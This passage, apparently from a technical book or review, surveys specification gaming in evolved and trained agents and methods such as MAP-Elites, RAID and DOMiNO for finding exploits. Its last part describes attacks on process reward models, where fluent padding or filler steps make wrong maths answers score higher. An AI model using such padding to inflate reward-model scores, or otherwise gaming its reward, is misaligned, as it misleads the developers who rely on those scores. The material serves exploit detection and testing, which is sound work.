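One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was jumping about. The copper tracks on the board were acting as an aerial, and the circuit was amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory instead of generating a wave itself. Bird and Layzell, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, noted that "the fitness function rewarded amplifiers, even if the output signal was noise".

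Dharna and colleagues class this as a flaw in the environment, but the scoring rule contributed at least as much. It rewarded noise, and it measured so briefly that a stray signal could look steady. They don't describe a fix. Possible ones include measuring for longer, which changes the reward function, and shielding the room, which changes the environment. Shielding would also have been a good test, because a true oscillator would have kept working. Bird and Layzell were looking for unusual uses of hardware, but as Dharna and colleagues describe it, the search selected for score and didn't reward circuits for differing from one another.

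### Why a search for diversity often isn't needed

Lehman and colleagues suggest that a loophole is often simpler to reach than the intended behaviour. A single tall block can fall over, for example, while walking requires joints that move in the right order. Their collection also includes a case where evolution often found the simpler solution without any cheating. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. They expected a textbook design that steers gently from side to side, but many of the robots spiralled towards the light. A very large share of the possible settings produced a spiral, while only a tiny share had the delicate balance that the textbook design required.

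Almost any search will find a loophole that takes up much of the search space. Searching for diverse solutions should help more with exploits that occupy a small region or can only be reached through low-scoring solutions. Many of the famous loopholes were probably easy to find, since ordinary searches found them by accident.

### The robot that walked without its feet

The best-known case from a quality-diversity search is a six-legged robot, which Cully, Clune and colleagues described in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014). They wanted the robot to keep walking after damage, so they first ran a search in simulation to find a large number of different gaits. Once damaged, the robot took less than two minutes to try some of these gaits and settle on one that still worked.

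MAP-Elites built the stock of gaits, using walking speed as the reward. Its six behaviour descriptors, one for each leg, recorded the fraction of the time that the leg's foot touched the ground. One corner of the grid is for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground.

The team assumed that nothing could fill that corner. Lehman and colleagues report that the search filled it anyway. On the video, the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. (The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the feet could touch the ground at the start without spoiling the result.)

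MAP-Elites makes this possible because the grid has a cell for every combination of descriptor values, even if no one can imagine a robot that belongs there. The first robot to fall on its back and twitch forward a few centimetres would get the empty cell, because it competes only with robots that also keep their feet off the ground. Faster descendants could then replace it. In an ordinary search for the fastest gait, it would have to compete with every upright walker and would probably lose. Lehman and colleagues don't trace the elbow-walker's ancestry, so it may have evolved another way, perhaps from a neighbouring gait with very little foot contact.

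Before the search starts, a designer could mark the empty cells that nothing should be able to fill. If they stay empty, that proves little, since the search may have missed a solution. But if Sims had run MAP-Elites and sorted his creatures by how much their joints moved, a fast creature in the cell for no joint movement would have revealed the falling trick before anyone watched a video. This works only if the descriptor happens to make the exploit look impossible. If he had sorted them by weight, a tall, rigid creature would have looked normal in its cell.

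There is also some evidence that a six-legged robot can learn to walk upside down without a diversity search. *Competitiveness of MAP-Elites against Proximal Policy Optimization on locomotion tasks* (2020) compared MAP-Elites with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO on a simulated six-legged robot. PPO, which optimized only reward, quite often produced a robot that flipped over and walked on its back. The paper attributes this partly to the shape of the model, whose lower legs extend above the knee joints.

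PPO seems to have got stuck on the upside-down gait, which the paper describes as a local optimum, meaning a solution that small changes only make worse. In the set-up where this gait appeared, the robots trained with PPO travelled a median of 1.5 metres, against 3 metres for the best robots from MAP-Elites. The paper doesn't say how often the flip occurred, or whether the flipped robots kept all their feet off the ground.

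MAP-Elites may have been most useful for the elbow-walker after the search found it, because the archive stored that gait next to the upright ones and labelled each by how much each foot touched the ground. From the label, the designers learned that they had been wrong about something. A PPO run that settles on the upside-down gait returns only that gait.

### The humanoid that slid on its hips

Dharna and colleagues report a similar result from Batra and colleagues, who developed PPGA, the quality-diversity algorithm that uses PPO to improve its solutions. The task was a standard benchmark in which a simulated humanoid must move forward as fast as possible. The descriptors were the fractions of time each foot spent on the ground.

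The benchmark normally ends a trial when the robot's torso drops below a set height. This saves computing time and makes learning easier. Otherwise, a robot that walked well for ten seconds and then thrashed on the floor would accumulate penalties for wasted energy, and the training algorithm would count those penalties against the earlier good steps.

Batra and colleagues had assumed that a robot couldn't move forward without its feet ever touching the ground. When they removed the height cutoff to see what PPGA would find, the robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Both feet spent almost no time on the ground.

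This run differed from an ordinary run on the benchmark in both the kind of search and the cutoff, and the account doesn't separate their effects. The cutoff clearly mattered, because with it in force, a trial would have ended almost as soon as the robot dropped to the floor, before it could learn to slide. The benchmark's rule would have kept the cell empty and made it look impossible to fill.

Diversity's role is harder to judge. PPGA gave the sliding robot a cell of its own, where it didn't have to outrun an upright one. But Dharna and colleagues don't report the sliding robot's speed or what PPO alone did without the cutoff. If sliding is easy to learn and reasonably fast, PPO might have found it too, as it found the upside-down gait on six legs. If sliding is much slower than running, nothing in an ordinary search would have preserved it once the search found running.

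They also describe PPGA as based on novelty search, but the algorithm selects for score as well, according to Batra and colleagues' own paper, *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023). So the robot did not slide merely because sliding was new, since a robot that lay on the floor with its feet up would have lost its cell to one that slid.

The cutoff is the most useful detail for a tester because the reward function itself rewarded sliding, and only the cutoff prevented it. Someone who reuses that reward function in an environment without a cutoff, perhaps because the robot sometimes needs to crawl, could see the sliding return. Running the search once with such a safeguard and once without it would show which exploits the safeguard prevents.

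### The gripper that forced itself open

A third case in Lehman and colleagues' collection also used MAP-Elites. Ecarlat and colleagues used it to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many different places as possible. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily. The search found a fast sweeping movement that struck the box in a way that forced the gripper's fingers apart, so that they gripped it. The arm could then carry the box to a broad range of positions. The flaw was in the environment, because the lock on the gripper gave way under force. Lehman and colleagues don't report a fix.

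The collection contains a similar story about a search with a single goal. Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving networks to move a robot arm to a target point when the search started taking five times as long as before. The arm's main motor had stopped working after a change to the simulator. The evolved networks got round this by turning the elbow slowly away from the target and whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round. The reported goal was only to reach the target, with no reward for variety, so a disabled part and a demanding task were enough to produce the workaround here.

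### Exploits or unexpected solutions?

Lehman and colleagues list the six-legged robot's elbow-walking among the unexpected but valid solutions, a category for results that neither subvert the experimenter's intent nor depend on a bug. Dharna and colleagues call hip-sliding an exploit and describe the six-legged robot's gait as a similar one. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune co-wrote both collections, and Clune also worked on the robot. People this close to the experiment have classified the gait both ways, so the gait alone doesn't determine whether it is an exploit.

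Whether a gait counts as an exploit depends on the true objective. Cully and colleagues wanted a stock of gaits for a damaged robot, and a robot with broken feet might well need to walk on its elbows, so for them the gait was a good find. If the robot had been carrying a camera on its back, the same gait with the same score would have been an exploit. Batra and colleagues wanted to find out which gaits were possible for the humanoid, and this was one of them. Anyone who wanted the humanoid to walk would call its gait an exploit, because it earns its reward for speed without walking.

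Dharna and colleagues also say at one point that the humanoid was exploiting bugs in the physics engine, but their account doesn't describe a bug. The robot slid because nothing ended the trial when it fell, so a missing rule seems a better explanation. Whether the slide would carry over to a real humanoid on a real floor depends on how well the simulator handles friction.

The elbow-walker also showed that a descriptor may not measure what people think it does. Lehman and colleagues write that the corner cell was supposed to require walking without using any legs. But the descriptors measured only contact by the feet, so the robot could fill the cell by walking on its elbows, which are part of its legs. When a cell that people expected to be empty is filled, the cause may be a flaw in the reward function, the environment or the descriptor, or just a mistaken belief about what a robot can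 do. Somebody has to look at the behaviour to find out which.

A suspected loophole can also turn out to be a valid solution. Babak Hodjat set an evolutionary system a standard logic problem, in which a set of rules has to pass on the correct one of several input signals. Some of the evolved solutions had fewer rules than seemed possible. The experimenters thought that evolution had exploited a bug in the scoring, so they tested the solutions on every possible input. Every answer was correct. The solutions needed fewer rules because they relied on the order in which the system evaluated them. Such an exhaustive test is impossible for a robot's gait, because nobody can try it in every situation the robot might meet.

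### What anecdotes can and can't show

The first collection contains 32 stories, chosen from 90 submitted in response to a call sent to mailing lists, and describes them as a "greatest hits" selection. Dharna and colleagues asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and directly approached some researchers who they already knew had a good story. Ten of their 26 anecdotes were already public, and they count the rest as new.

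Both collections are therefore full of surprises by design. Neither reports how many experiments people ran in total, including those in which nothing odd happened. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. That may well be true, and many practitioners would probably agree, but the 32 stories could have come from a few hundred experiments or a hundred thousand, so they don't show how often surprises occur.

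These stories undercount the exploits, even though the way people collected them exaggerates how typical the exploits are. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version, so many exploits never reach print. Others must go unnoticed. Krcah found his somersaulting poles only because he looked at the creatures as well as their scores.

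Anecdotes are good evidence that something can happen. Bird and Layzell's radio is enough to show that a circuit can score highly by using signals from outside the experiment. The accounts also describe the mechanism in enough detail for another designer to check for the same flaw. But some are better supported than others. Bird and Layzell published a paper about their circuit, while the story of the sliding humanoid comes from what Batra and colleagues told Dharna and colleagues.

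We can't tell from the number of anecdotes whether quality-diversity search is better at finding exploits. Most of the exploits in the first collection came from ordinary evolution, but researchers have also been using it for much longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 experiments that selected for score produced 30 exploits, a rate of 3 percent, and that experiments with quality-diversity search produced 3. The rate for quality-diversity search would be 30 percent if there were 10 such experiments, but only 1 percent if there were 300.

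Lehman and colleagues propose a survey asking researchers how often their experiments surprise them. It would help estimate how common such surprises are, although it would still depend on what people noticed and remembered. To compare the two methods, someone would have to run both on the same reward function with the same amount of computing and count the distinct exploits each finds. Among these cases, the comparison of PPO and MAP-Elites on the six-legged robot comes closest, but it measured how far the robots travelled rather than how many exploits each method found.

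## How is a search for diverse exploits set up, and does it beat repeated training?

Fuchs and colleagues at the games company Electronic Arts tried both a search for diverse exploits and repeated training on the computer-controlled goalie in an ice-hockey game. A tester setting up such a search has to choose what to vary, what counts as a good result, what counts as a different result, and who confirms that a result is an exploit.

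### The four choices

A search can vary policies, usually by changing the weights of a neural network, or it can vary fixed sequences of actions, programs, or texts such as questions to a language model. A fixed sequence of button presses in a game is easy to store and replay, but it may fail if the player starts one step to the left. A policy reacts to what happens, so it can show that an exploit works from many starting positions, but training one usually takes longer than finding a fixed sequence.

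There are three common ways to define quality. The table applies them, with invented numbers, to the tidying robot described earlier, which earns a point for each item that leaves the camera's view. Two of the items in the cupboard belong there.

| Behaviour | Raw reward | Items in their proper place | Reward minus items in place | Reward, if a check finds items out of place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
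| Turns the camera to the wall | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Pushes items under the sofa | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Fills the nearest cupboard | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Tidies up | 6 | 6 | 0 | Rejected |

Raw reward requires no knowledge of the true objective, but the results mix exploits with legitimate solutions, and somebody has to sort them afterwards.

Subtracting a measure of the true objective from the reward steers the search towards exploits. That measure is hard to get, since a designer who had one that was accurate and easy to compute would probably use it as the reward function. The subtraction can also favour behaviour that doesn't matter, because training would move past it to behaviour with a higher reward. For example, a robot that hides one item and smashes a lamp might get a reward of 1 and a true value of −10, and the difference of 11 would put it at the top of the list.

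If the search counts a solution's reward only when a check confirms a failure, the check needs only a yes-or-no result, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is wrong. But the search then discards every legitimate solution, including any that was a few mutations away from an exploit.

The tester also needs a rule for what counts as different. They can choose descriptors by hand or derive them automatically from a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each situation and what it does there. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) computes descriptors this way, and *Diversity Through Occupancy Measure* (2025) uses a similar estimate to place policies in a MAP-Elites archive. Fuchs and colleagues prefer a hand-written rule, so that game testers who know nothing about reinforcement learning can understand and adjust it.

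A program, a model or a person can confirm the exploits. Programs and models are fast but sometimes wrong, and people can review only a short list.

### How RAID works

Fuchs and colleagues tested a pre-release version of EA SPORTS NHL 26. Human testers look for moves that beat its goalie too easily, and they have to look again whenever the developers change the goalie or the game. Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery (RAID) is meant to save them some of this work.

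RAID varies the policy of a single attacker that starts near the centre line with only the goalie to beat. The attacker uses the same controls as a human player. It can act only once every five frames, and the software smooths its stick movements, so that its strategies don't depend on superhuman reactions. It is rewarded for scoring goals, and given smaller rewards for bringing the puck closer to the net and for taking shots that the game rates as promising. Two strategies count as different if they use different types of shot or shoot from places more than 2 metres apart. The game's developers then review the results.

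The procedure is:

1. Train an agent until it scores in 90 percent of its attempts or goes 50,000 training steps without improving.
2. Let its best version play until it has scored 100 goals, then record the average position of the shots and the most common type.
3. Add this strategy to a list, unless the agent scores in fewer than 10 percent of its attempts.
4. Train a new agent from scratch, paying it nothing for a strategy similar to one on the list.

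Step 4 is called reward masking. Suppose the first agent learns to score with backhand shots from a spot 5 metres in front of the net. The next agent gets no reward for a backhand taken 1.5 metres from that spot. It gets the full reward for a backhand taken 2.5 metres from the spot, or for a wrist shot from the spot itself.

The development team's feedback led to the 2-metre rule, and a tester who gets too many similar results can raise the distance to 4 metres. A tester can also add known strategies to the list before the first round, such as exploits that the studio couldn't fix or moves that it wants players to use.

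RAID ran on one PC with a single graphics card. Ten rounds took 14 hours, and a separate run of 30 rounds took 48.

### Twenty restarts against ten rounds

Fuchs and colleagues compared RAID with the 20 restarts mentioned earlier, which all used the full reward. Nine of the restarted agents took a snapshot from the left of the goal, and the other 11 took a backhand from the right. RAID found both strategies and eight more.

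RAID had an advantage in that count because it used the same rule to steer the search and to decide which strategies counted as different. A strategy also needed to work in only 10 percent of attempts to be listed, and a game designer may not mind one that fails nine times out of ten.

The developers' review is better evidence. When Fuchs and colleagues first showed them RAID's results, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. The experiment used an outdated version of the game, so these exploits were still in it. The restarts produced only two patterns, so they are unlikely to have matched more than two of the six. Fuchs and colleagues don't say which strategies are exploits, to avoid helping players cheat, so readers can't tell whether the restarts matched any.

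It isn't clear which method used more computing. Each restart took between 16 and 152 minutes, so all 20 took between 5 and 51 hours, compared with 14 hours for ten rounds of RAID. Shihab and Afrin later made a fairer comparison by giving competing methods equal budgets in their tests on a process reward model.

More restarts might eventually have found a third pattern. If one run in ten led to a third pattern, 20 runs would still miss it 12 percent of the time. But matching RAID's ten strategies would probably take very many restarts.

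The comparison involves one goalie in one game, and Fuchs and colleagues report only two runs of RAID in detail. Most strategies were similar across the two runs, but each run's eighth-round strategy didn't appear in the other, so a tester who wants a fuller list should run RAID more than once. People had already found all six confirmed exploits. RAID could therefore save testers from repeating work, but these results don't show that it finds exploits they miss.

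### Goals without a shot, and other gaps in the rule

Some agents surprised the researchers by scoring without taking a shot. This exposed a bug in RAID, which at first recorded a strategy only when the player shot the puck. Because it recorded nothing for a goal without a shot, the next agent could earn the full reward for the same trick. The corrected version uses the puck's last position before the goal if there was no shot.

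Averaging the shot positions causes another problem. In the eighth round of one run, the agent learned to shoot from two different places, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots came from more than 2 metres from the average position, so later agents could still earn rewards for shooting from there. If an agent shot equally often from two spots 6 metres apart, the average would lie 3 metres from each, and the mask would cover neither. Fuchs and colleagues suggest grouping the shots into clusters before averaging.

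Although the rule applies only to the end of an attack, it also led the agents to learn different ways of getting there. Two of them shot from nearly the same place after approaching it from opposite sides, one to take a backhand and the other a snapshot.

New strategies became rarer as the list grew. In the 30-round run, the first ten agents all passed the 10 percent threshold, but only nine of the next 20 did, for a total of 19 strategies. Fuchs and colleagues stopped the search when only three of the last 11 agents had passed.

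The goalie did not necessarily have 19 weaknesses. An agent can fail because it got stuck, so RAID leaves weak strategies off the list to let a later agent try the same kind of shot again. The total also depends on the rule, since RAID would probably have run out of strategies sooner if it had ignored the type of shot.

### The flaw was in the goalie

An attacker is supposed to score goals, and the reward was mostly for doing that. The flaw was in the goalie, which let in shots it should have stopped. In Dharna and colleagues' terms, the attackers were mostly getting past the environment's intended constraints rather than gaming the reward.

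The NHL study is therefore only indirect evidence that reward masking can expose a bad reward function. In principle, the same procedure would work on the tidying robot, with masks replacing the designer's patches. If every round found the highest reward still available, the tester could stop once the robot tidied up properly, because no remaining exploit would score higher than proper tidying. But training can miss the highest reward, as the difference between RAID's two runs shows, so it would be sensible to continue for a few more rounds.

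### When restarts do well

Restarts did better in a study of a football game. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* introduces SIPO, which also trains one policy after another. SIPO adds a reward for reaching situations unlike those earlier policies reached, instead of cancelling the reward for similar behaviour. It gives this extra reward more weight when the new policy is too similar to an earlier one.

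Each method trained four policies, and the study counted how many different passing routes they found. All the methods got the same amount of simulated play, and the figures are averages over three runs. RSPO is the reward-switching method mentioned earlier. SMERL trains its policies together and rewards variety only in those that already score well.

| Football scenario | Restarts | SIPO | RSPO | SMERL |
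|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three against one | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Counter-attack | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Corner | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

(SIPO has two versions, and these figures are for the one that measures difference with a learned network.)

In the three-against-one scenario, SIPO's lead over restarts is too small to mean much with three runs. RSPO did worse than restarts in two of the three scenarios, and SMERL did worse in all three. SIPO's developers ran these tests and may have tuned their method more carefully than the others. The results still show that a method designed to produce variety can produce less of it than restarts do.

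Each method can find at most four routes with four policies, which makes it hard for one to do much better than the others. SIPO found 5.7 routes on average when it trained ten policies in the three-against-one scenario, but the study gives no figure for ten restarts.

Restarts found nearly three football strategies in four attempts, but only two hockey strategies in 20. A tester can run a few restarts first to see which case is closer to their own. If all the restarts find the same strategy, a search for variety is probably worth the effort.

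### One after another, all together, or in an archive

Training policies together is harder than training them in sequence, although it sounds more efficient. If ten policies are trained together, the program has to keep the policies in all 45 pairs different while all ten are changing. In sequence, the tenth policy only has to differ from nine that no longer change.

*Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* compares sequential and joint training in a simple world where an agent gets a reward for reaching any landmark. With four landmarks, sequential training found 3.5 on average and joint training found 2.0. With five, sequential training found 4.5 and joint training found 2.2.

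In sequential training, though, an early find can block a better combination of strategies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three good places to hit a backhand lie in a line, 1.5 metres apart. Shots from the middle succeed 90 percent of the time, shots from either end 85 percent, and shots from anywhere else at most 40 percent. The two ends are 3 metres apart, so a list with room for two strategies could hold both. But if the first agent finds the middle, the 2-metre mask covers both ends, and the second agent can succeed at most 40 percent of the time.

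The study proves that halving the required distance removes this disadvantage. If every round finds the best strategy available, the sequential policies then earn at least as much in total as the best joint set under the original distance. In the example, a 1-metre mask lets the second agent shoot from one end, for a total of 175 instead of 170. However, the strategies can be more alike, so a person has more near-duplicates to review.

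MAP-Elites builds on what it has already found, while RAID trains each new agent from scratch. MAP-Elites also keeps improving the elite in each cell. RAID's mask removes any reward for improving a strategy that is already on the list, so a weak version of an exploit can stay there and lead a tester to underestimate how serious the exploit is.

RAID needs only a rule for judging whether two strategies are similar, rather than a grid. It also uses an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, which works much better than random mutation for large neural networks. Fuchs and colleagues didn't try MAP-Elites on the goalie, so the NHL study doesn't show which of the two would have found more exploits.

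### Rewarding difference with DOMiNO

A program can also train a set of policies together and pay each a bonus for being different. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, use features such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and average them over everything a policy does. The bonus for policy i depends on the policy j whose averages are closest to its own:

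bonus = φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ),

where φ holds the features at the current moment and ψ a policy's averages. Suppose that the only features are whether the left and the right foot touch the ground. Policy i has averages of 0.9 and 0.5, and its nearest neighbour has 0.5 and 0.5. The difference is 0.4 for the left foot and 0 for the right, so policy i gets a bonus of 0.4 whenever its left foot is down. This pushes it further away from its neighbour. In one version, the bonus shrinks as the two policies approach a distance that the designer has chosen, and changes sign beyond it.

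DOMiNO keeps scores high by training one policy on the reward alone and requiring the others to reach a set fraction of its reward. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) explains that DOMiNO gives more weight to the reward when a policy is below this threshold and more weight to being different when it is above.

With the share set at 90 percent, DOMiNO found ten ways for a simulated two-legged robot to stand, including standing on both legs, balancing on either one, spreading its legs and stamping. Zahavy and colleagues then altered the robot or its surroundings, for example by disabling two of its joints for short periods, and picked whichever of the ten policies coped best. After large changes, the chosen policy scored 1.5 to 2 times as much as a single policy trained in the ordinary way. They stress that they aren't claiming DOMiNO beats other methods.

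A tester looking for exploits has to set the threshold carefully. The tidying robot can score 10 by turning the camera. A threshold of 90 percent of that score would admit the sofa exploit, which scores 9, but exclude the cupboard exploit, which scores 7 and still beats proper tidying. The tester would have to lower the threshold to 60 percent, which requires knowing roughly what proper tidying scores.

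Fuchs and colleagues decided against DOMiNO because of reports that it is unstable and fails to produce variety in complex settings. They cite *Discovering Creative Behaviors through DUPLEX* (Leon, Riccio and colleagues, 2024), which describes two separate problems.

The instability affects a version of DOMiNO in which a neural network predicts the features that each policy will encounter. The network learns while the policies train, so the bonus keeps changing. Another version uses a running average of the features instead, which is more stable but requires a separate average for every task.

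Leon and colleagues tested the averaging version of DOMiNO in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 and found that all its policies drove in much the same way, even when a policy needed to earn only 1 percent of what the best one earned. This suggests that DOMiNO may struggle in complex games, but the result needs an independent check. They did only three training runs, because each took at least a week, and they were comparing DOMiNO with their own method, DUPLEX.

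DUPLEX also had trouble without its lower limit on performance. Its most varied policies failed to finish the lap, each in a different way. A bonus for variety seems to need some minimum standard, since there are usually far more ways to fail than to succeed. RAID largely avoids this problem because it gives no bonus for being different. It also avoids a shifting bonus, because its list doesn't change while an agent is training.

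### Exploits that arose from competition

New exploits can also appear without any list or bonus when the opponents keep learning. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained the hide-and-seek agents mentioned earlier, as two teams in a simulated world with boxes, ramps and walls. At each moment, the hiders got 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite score. The hiders had the first 40 percent of each game to prepare. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but earned nothing for doing so.

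| Stage | What the agents learned | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders lock the ramps far from the shelter | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride boxes to the shelter | About 380 million |
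| 6 | Hiders lock the boxes before building | Later still |

(For their standard setup, Baker and colleagues elsewhere give 132 million games for stage 4, which took 34 hours of training.)

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last, and Baker told Quanta Magazine that the box riding, which they called surfing, surprised them. A seeker would bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, grab it and push itself along. This worked because the simulation let agents push themselves in any direction even when they were off the ground, so the box moved with its rider.

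Building shelters and using ramps look like reasonable play in a game that supplies boxes and ramps. Surfing is closer to an exploit, and it relied on a flaw in the environment. The hiders' defence didn't fix that flaw. To fix it, a designer would have to stop agents from pushing themselves while off the ground.

The hiders' defence worked somewhat like a mask. Once they had locked the ramps away, jumping in from a ramp no longer earned the seekers any reward, so the seekers had to find another strategy. RAID blocks a strategy because it is on a list, whereas the hiders blocked this one because it was beating them. Locking the ramps also changed the environment, and the seekers then used the ramps where the hiders had locked them to get onto the boxes.

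Competition isn't a dependable way to collect exploits, though. Neither team keeps a record of old strategies, so a tester has to save earlier versions of the agents or watch for changes during training. Baker and colleagues tracked how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents had locked. Reward alone was a poor indicator of new strategies. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all.

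The sequence also depended on the scale and variety of the training. When Baker and colleagues cut the amount of experience in each training update from 64,000 chunks to 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached the fourth stage. Fewer stages also appeared when the researchers made the playing area less random. All 34 hours of training in the standard setup produced a single sequence, in which each strategy had to be useful against the current opponents, so a flaw that helped neither team would have gone unnoticed.

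OpenAI also tried rewarding agents for reaching rarely visited situations instead of for winning. These agents moved objects around without apparent purpose. Novelty search had a similar problem in the maze without outer walls.

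## What does the search find in learned reward models?

The agents in the ice-hockey and hide-and-seek experiments earned points under rules that people wrote. Nobody can write such a rule for a sound mathematical argument, so developers often train a second neural network, a reward model, to predict how good a language model's output is. The reward model's loopholes are mistakes in what it has learned, and a tester can't find them by reading the code.

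In an August 2026 preprint, Shihab and Afrin used MAP-Elites to look for exploits in process reward models, which score each step of reasoning. The preprint also contains theorems about coverage and a test on a synthetic grid.

### How step scores become one score

Suppose a language model solves a maths problem in four steps. A process reward model scores each step from 0 to 1. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines this score as a rating of whether the step is correct and follows from the earlier ones. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several solutions, or as the reward in training. Both uses need a single score for the whole solution, so a program has to combine the step scores.

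If the four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, the mean is 0.75 and the minimum is 0.6. Good steps can make up for a bad one under the mean, but not under the minimum, where the worst step's score becomes the score for the whole solution. Some programs multiply the scores instead, or use only the last one.

Systems differ in how they combine step scores into one score for a solution. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which describes the Qwen model that Shihab and Afrin attacked, treats the product and the minimum as generally acceptable when each score is the probability that a step is correct. It favours the last score when each score estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. *TrajSelector* (2025), a system for choosing among solutions, uses the mean. An exploit of the mean is therefore a real problem only for systems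 that average step scores.

### Exploit gain

Shihab and Afrin start with a correct solution and edit it so that the final answer becomes wrong. If S is the combined score, x the original solution and x′ the edited one, then

exploit gain = S(x′) − S(x), if the answer goes from right to wrong and the score rises,

and the gain is 0 in every other case. If an edit makes the answer wrong and raises the score from 0.75 to 0.80, the gain is 0.05.

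A program compares the final answer with the known one, so no second learned model is needed to judge whether the edit did any harm. The program doesn't check whether the inserted sentences make sense. Any gain counts as an exploit, however small.

### A grid of 25 cells

The grid has one axis for the type of edit and one for its magnitude, with five levels of each.

| Type of edit | What it does | What the magnitude controls |
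|---|---|---|
| Confident conclusion | Gives a wrong answer with an unjustified, confident ending | Amount of text in the ending |
| Verification padding | Adds fluent checking steps around a wrong answer | Number of added steps |
| Authoritative wrapper | Puts a wrong answer in formal mathematical language | Density of formal language |
| Nearby overwrite | Changes the final number and nothing else | Size of the change |
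| Repeated assertion | States the wrong answer several times | Number of repetitions |

For each solution, the search scores five starting edits, one of each type, and then 40 mutations, for 45 evaluations in total. A mutation either switches to another type of edit or moves the edit's magnitude up or down one level. Each cell keeps the edit with the largest gain.

Unlike MAP-Elites on a robot, this search chooses the cell first and then writes the edit. It could try all 25 cells in turn, and 45 evaluations are more than enough for that.

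### Forty-four exploits under the mean and one under the minimum

The main run targeted Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model. It used 120 solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems. The search attacked the 107 solutions whose original answers a program could confirm.

Under the mean, 44 of 4,815 candidates were exploits. Their average gain was 0.087 and the largest was 0.294. Under the minimum, the search found one. (A smaller run on 67 solutions had found 16 and none.)

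Several of the 44 can come from the same problem, so the number of problems is a better measure of how common the weakness is. The search found an exploit for 18 of the 107 problems, or about 17 percent. The gain was above 0.1 for only four of these problems and above 0.2 for three. Since no score can exceed 1, the correct solution with the largest gain must have started at 0.706 or lower, a fairly poor score.

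### Why padding raises the mean

Most of the exploits in the archive were verification padding, and simple arithmetic explains why it works. Suppose that a solution has k steps with a mean score of r, and that someone adds m steps with a mean score of u. The original scores add up to kr and the new ones to mu, so the new mean is

(kr + mu) / (k + m).

Subtracting the original mean, r, gives the change:

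m/(k + m) × (u − r).

Adding steps raises the mean score if the new steps score higher on average than the existing ones, but it can't raise the minimum, because the lowest existing score is still counted.

The four-step solution from earlier has a mean score of 0.75. Suppose, with invented numbers, that changing its answer to a wrong one cuts the last step's score from 0.7 to 0.3, which lowers the mean to 0.65. The attacker then adds checking steps that score 0.95 each. Four of them raise the mean by 4/8 × (0.95 − 0.65) = 0.15, to 0.80.

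| Solution | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Wrong answer, no padding | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer, 2 added steps | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer, 4 added steps | 0.80 | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer, 8 added steps | 0.85 | 0.3 |

With two added steps, the wrong solution scores the same as the correct one, and a third would make it score higher. Each further step raises the mean by less, because the mean can never pass 0.95. If the correct solution's mean had been 0.95, padding of this quality could not have produced any exploit gain.

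Shihab and Afrin didn't test the other two ways of combining scores, but the same reasoning applies to them. Adding steps can't raise the product, because no step scores more than 1. Using only the last score would be worse than using the mean in this example, because one added step would raise the wrong solution's score to 0.95.

Using the minimum step score as the reward doesn't make a model safe from exploits. An edit can still raise the minimum by rewriting the lowest-scoring step instead of adding steps after it. A model may also give high scores to every step of a wrong solution.

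### Padding without deception

Shihab and Afrin first thought the added text had to be deceptive, with false claims of having checked the answer. They tested this by repeating the search with five plainer edits. Three damaged the reasoning by changing an intermediate number, dropping a step or swapping the numbers in a calculation. The other two added empty filler or restated the goal. All five also added 2 to the final number to make the answer wrong.

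The search found 47 exploits under the mean, and every one used filler or a restated goal. Edits that only damaged the reasoning produced none. Exploits therefore didn't need deception, at least for this model, as long as the added steps scored well. The test covers only three kinds of damage, so a cleverer kind might also raise the score.

In the main run, exploits filled ten of the archive's 25 cells. Each type of edit has only five cells, so at least two types must have worked. But three of the five types add more text as the edit's magnitude increases, and extra text that scores well raises the mean score regardless of its content. The ten cells may therefore all depend on one loophole, which a developer could largely close by no longer averaging the scores.

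### Harder problems and other models

On MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, the search attacked 82 solutions. It found 41 exploits under the mean, with a largest gain of 0.232, and 19 under the minimum, none with a gain above 0.020. Using the minimum removed nearly all the exploits on GSM8K, but on MATH-500 it mainly made them smaller.

The search also tested a process reward model from the RLHFlow project on the GSM8K solutions. It found 645 exploits under the mean and 675 under the minimum, and they filled every cell of the grid. The largest gain under the mean was 0.005, so a tester who ignored gains below 0.01 would find no exploits there. Coverage alone would make RLHFlow's model, at 100 percent, look much easier to exploit than Qwen's, at 40 percent.

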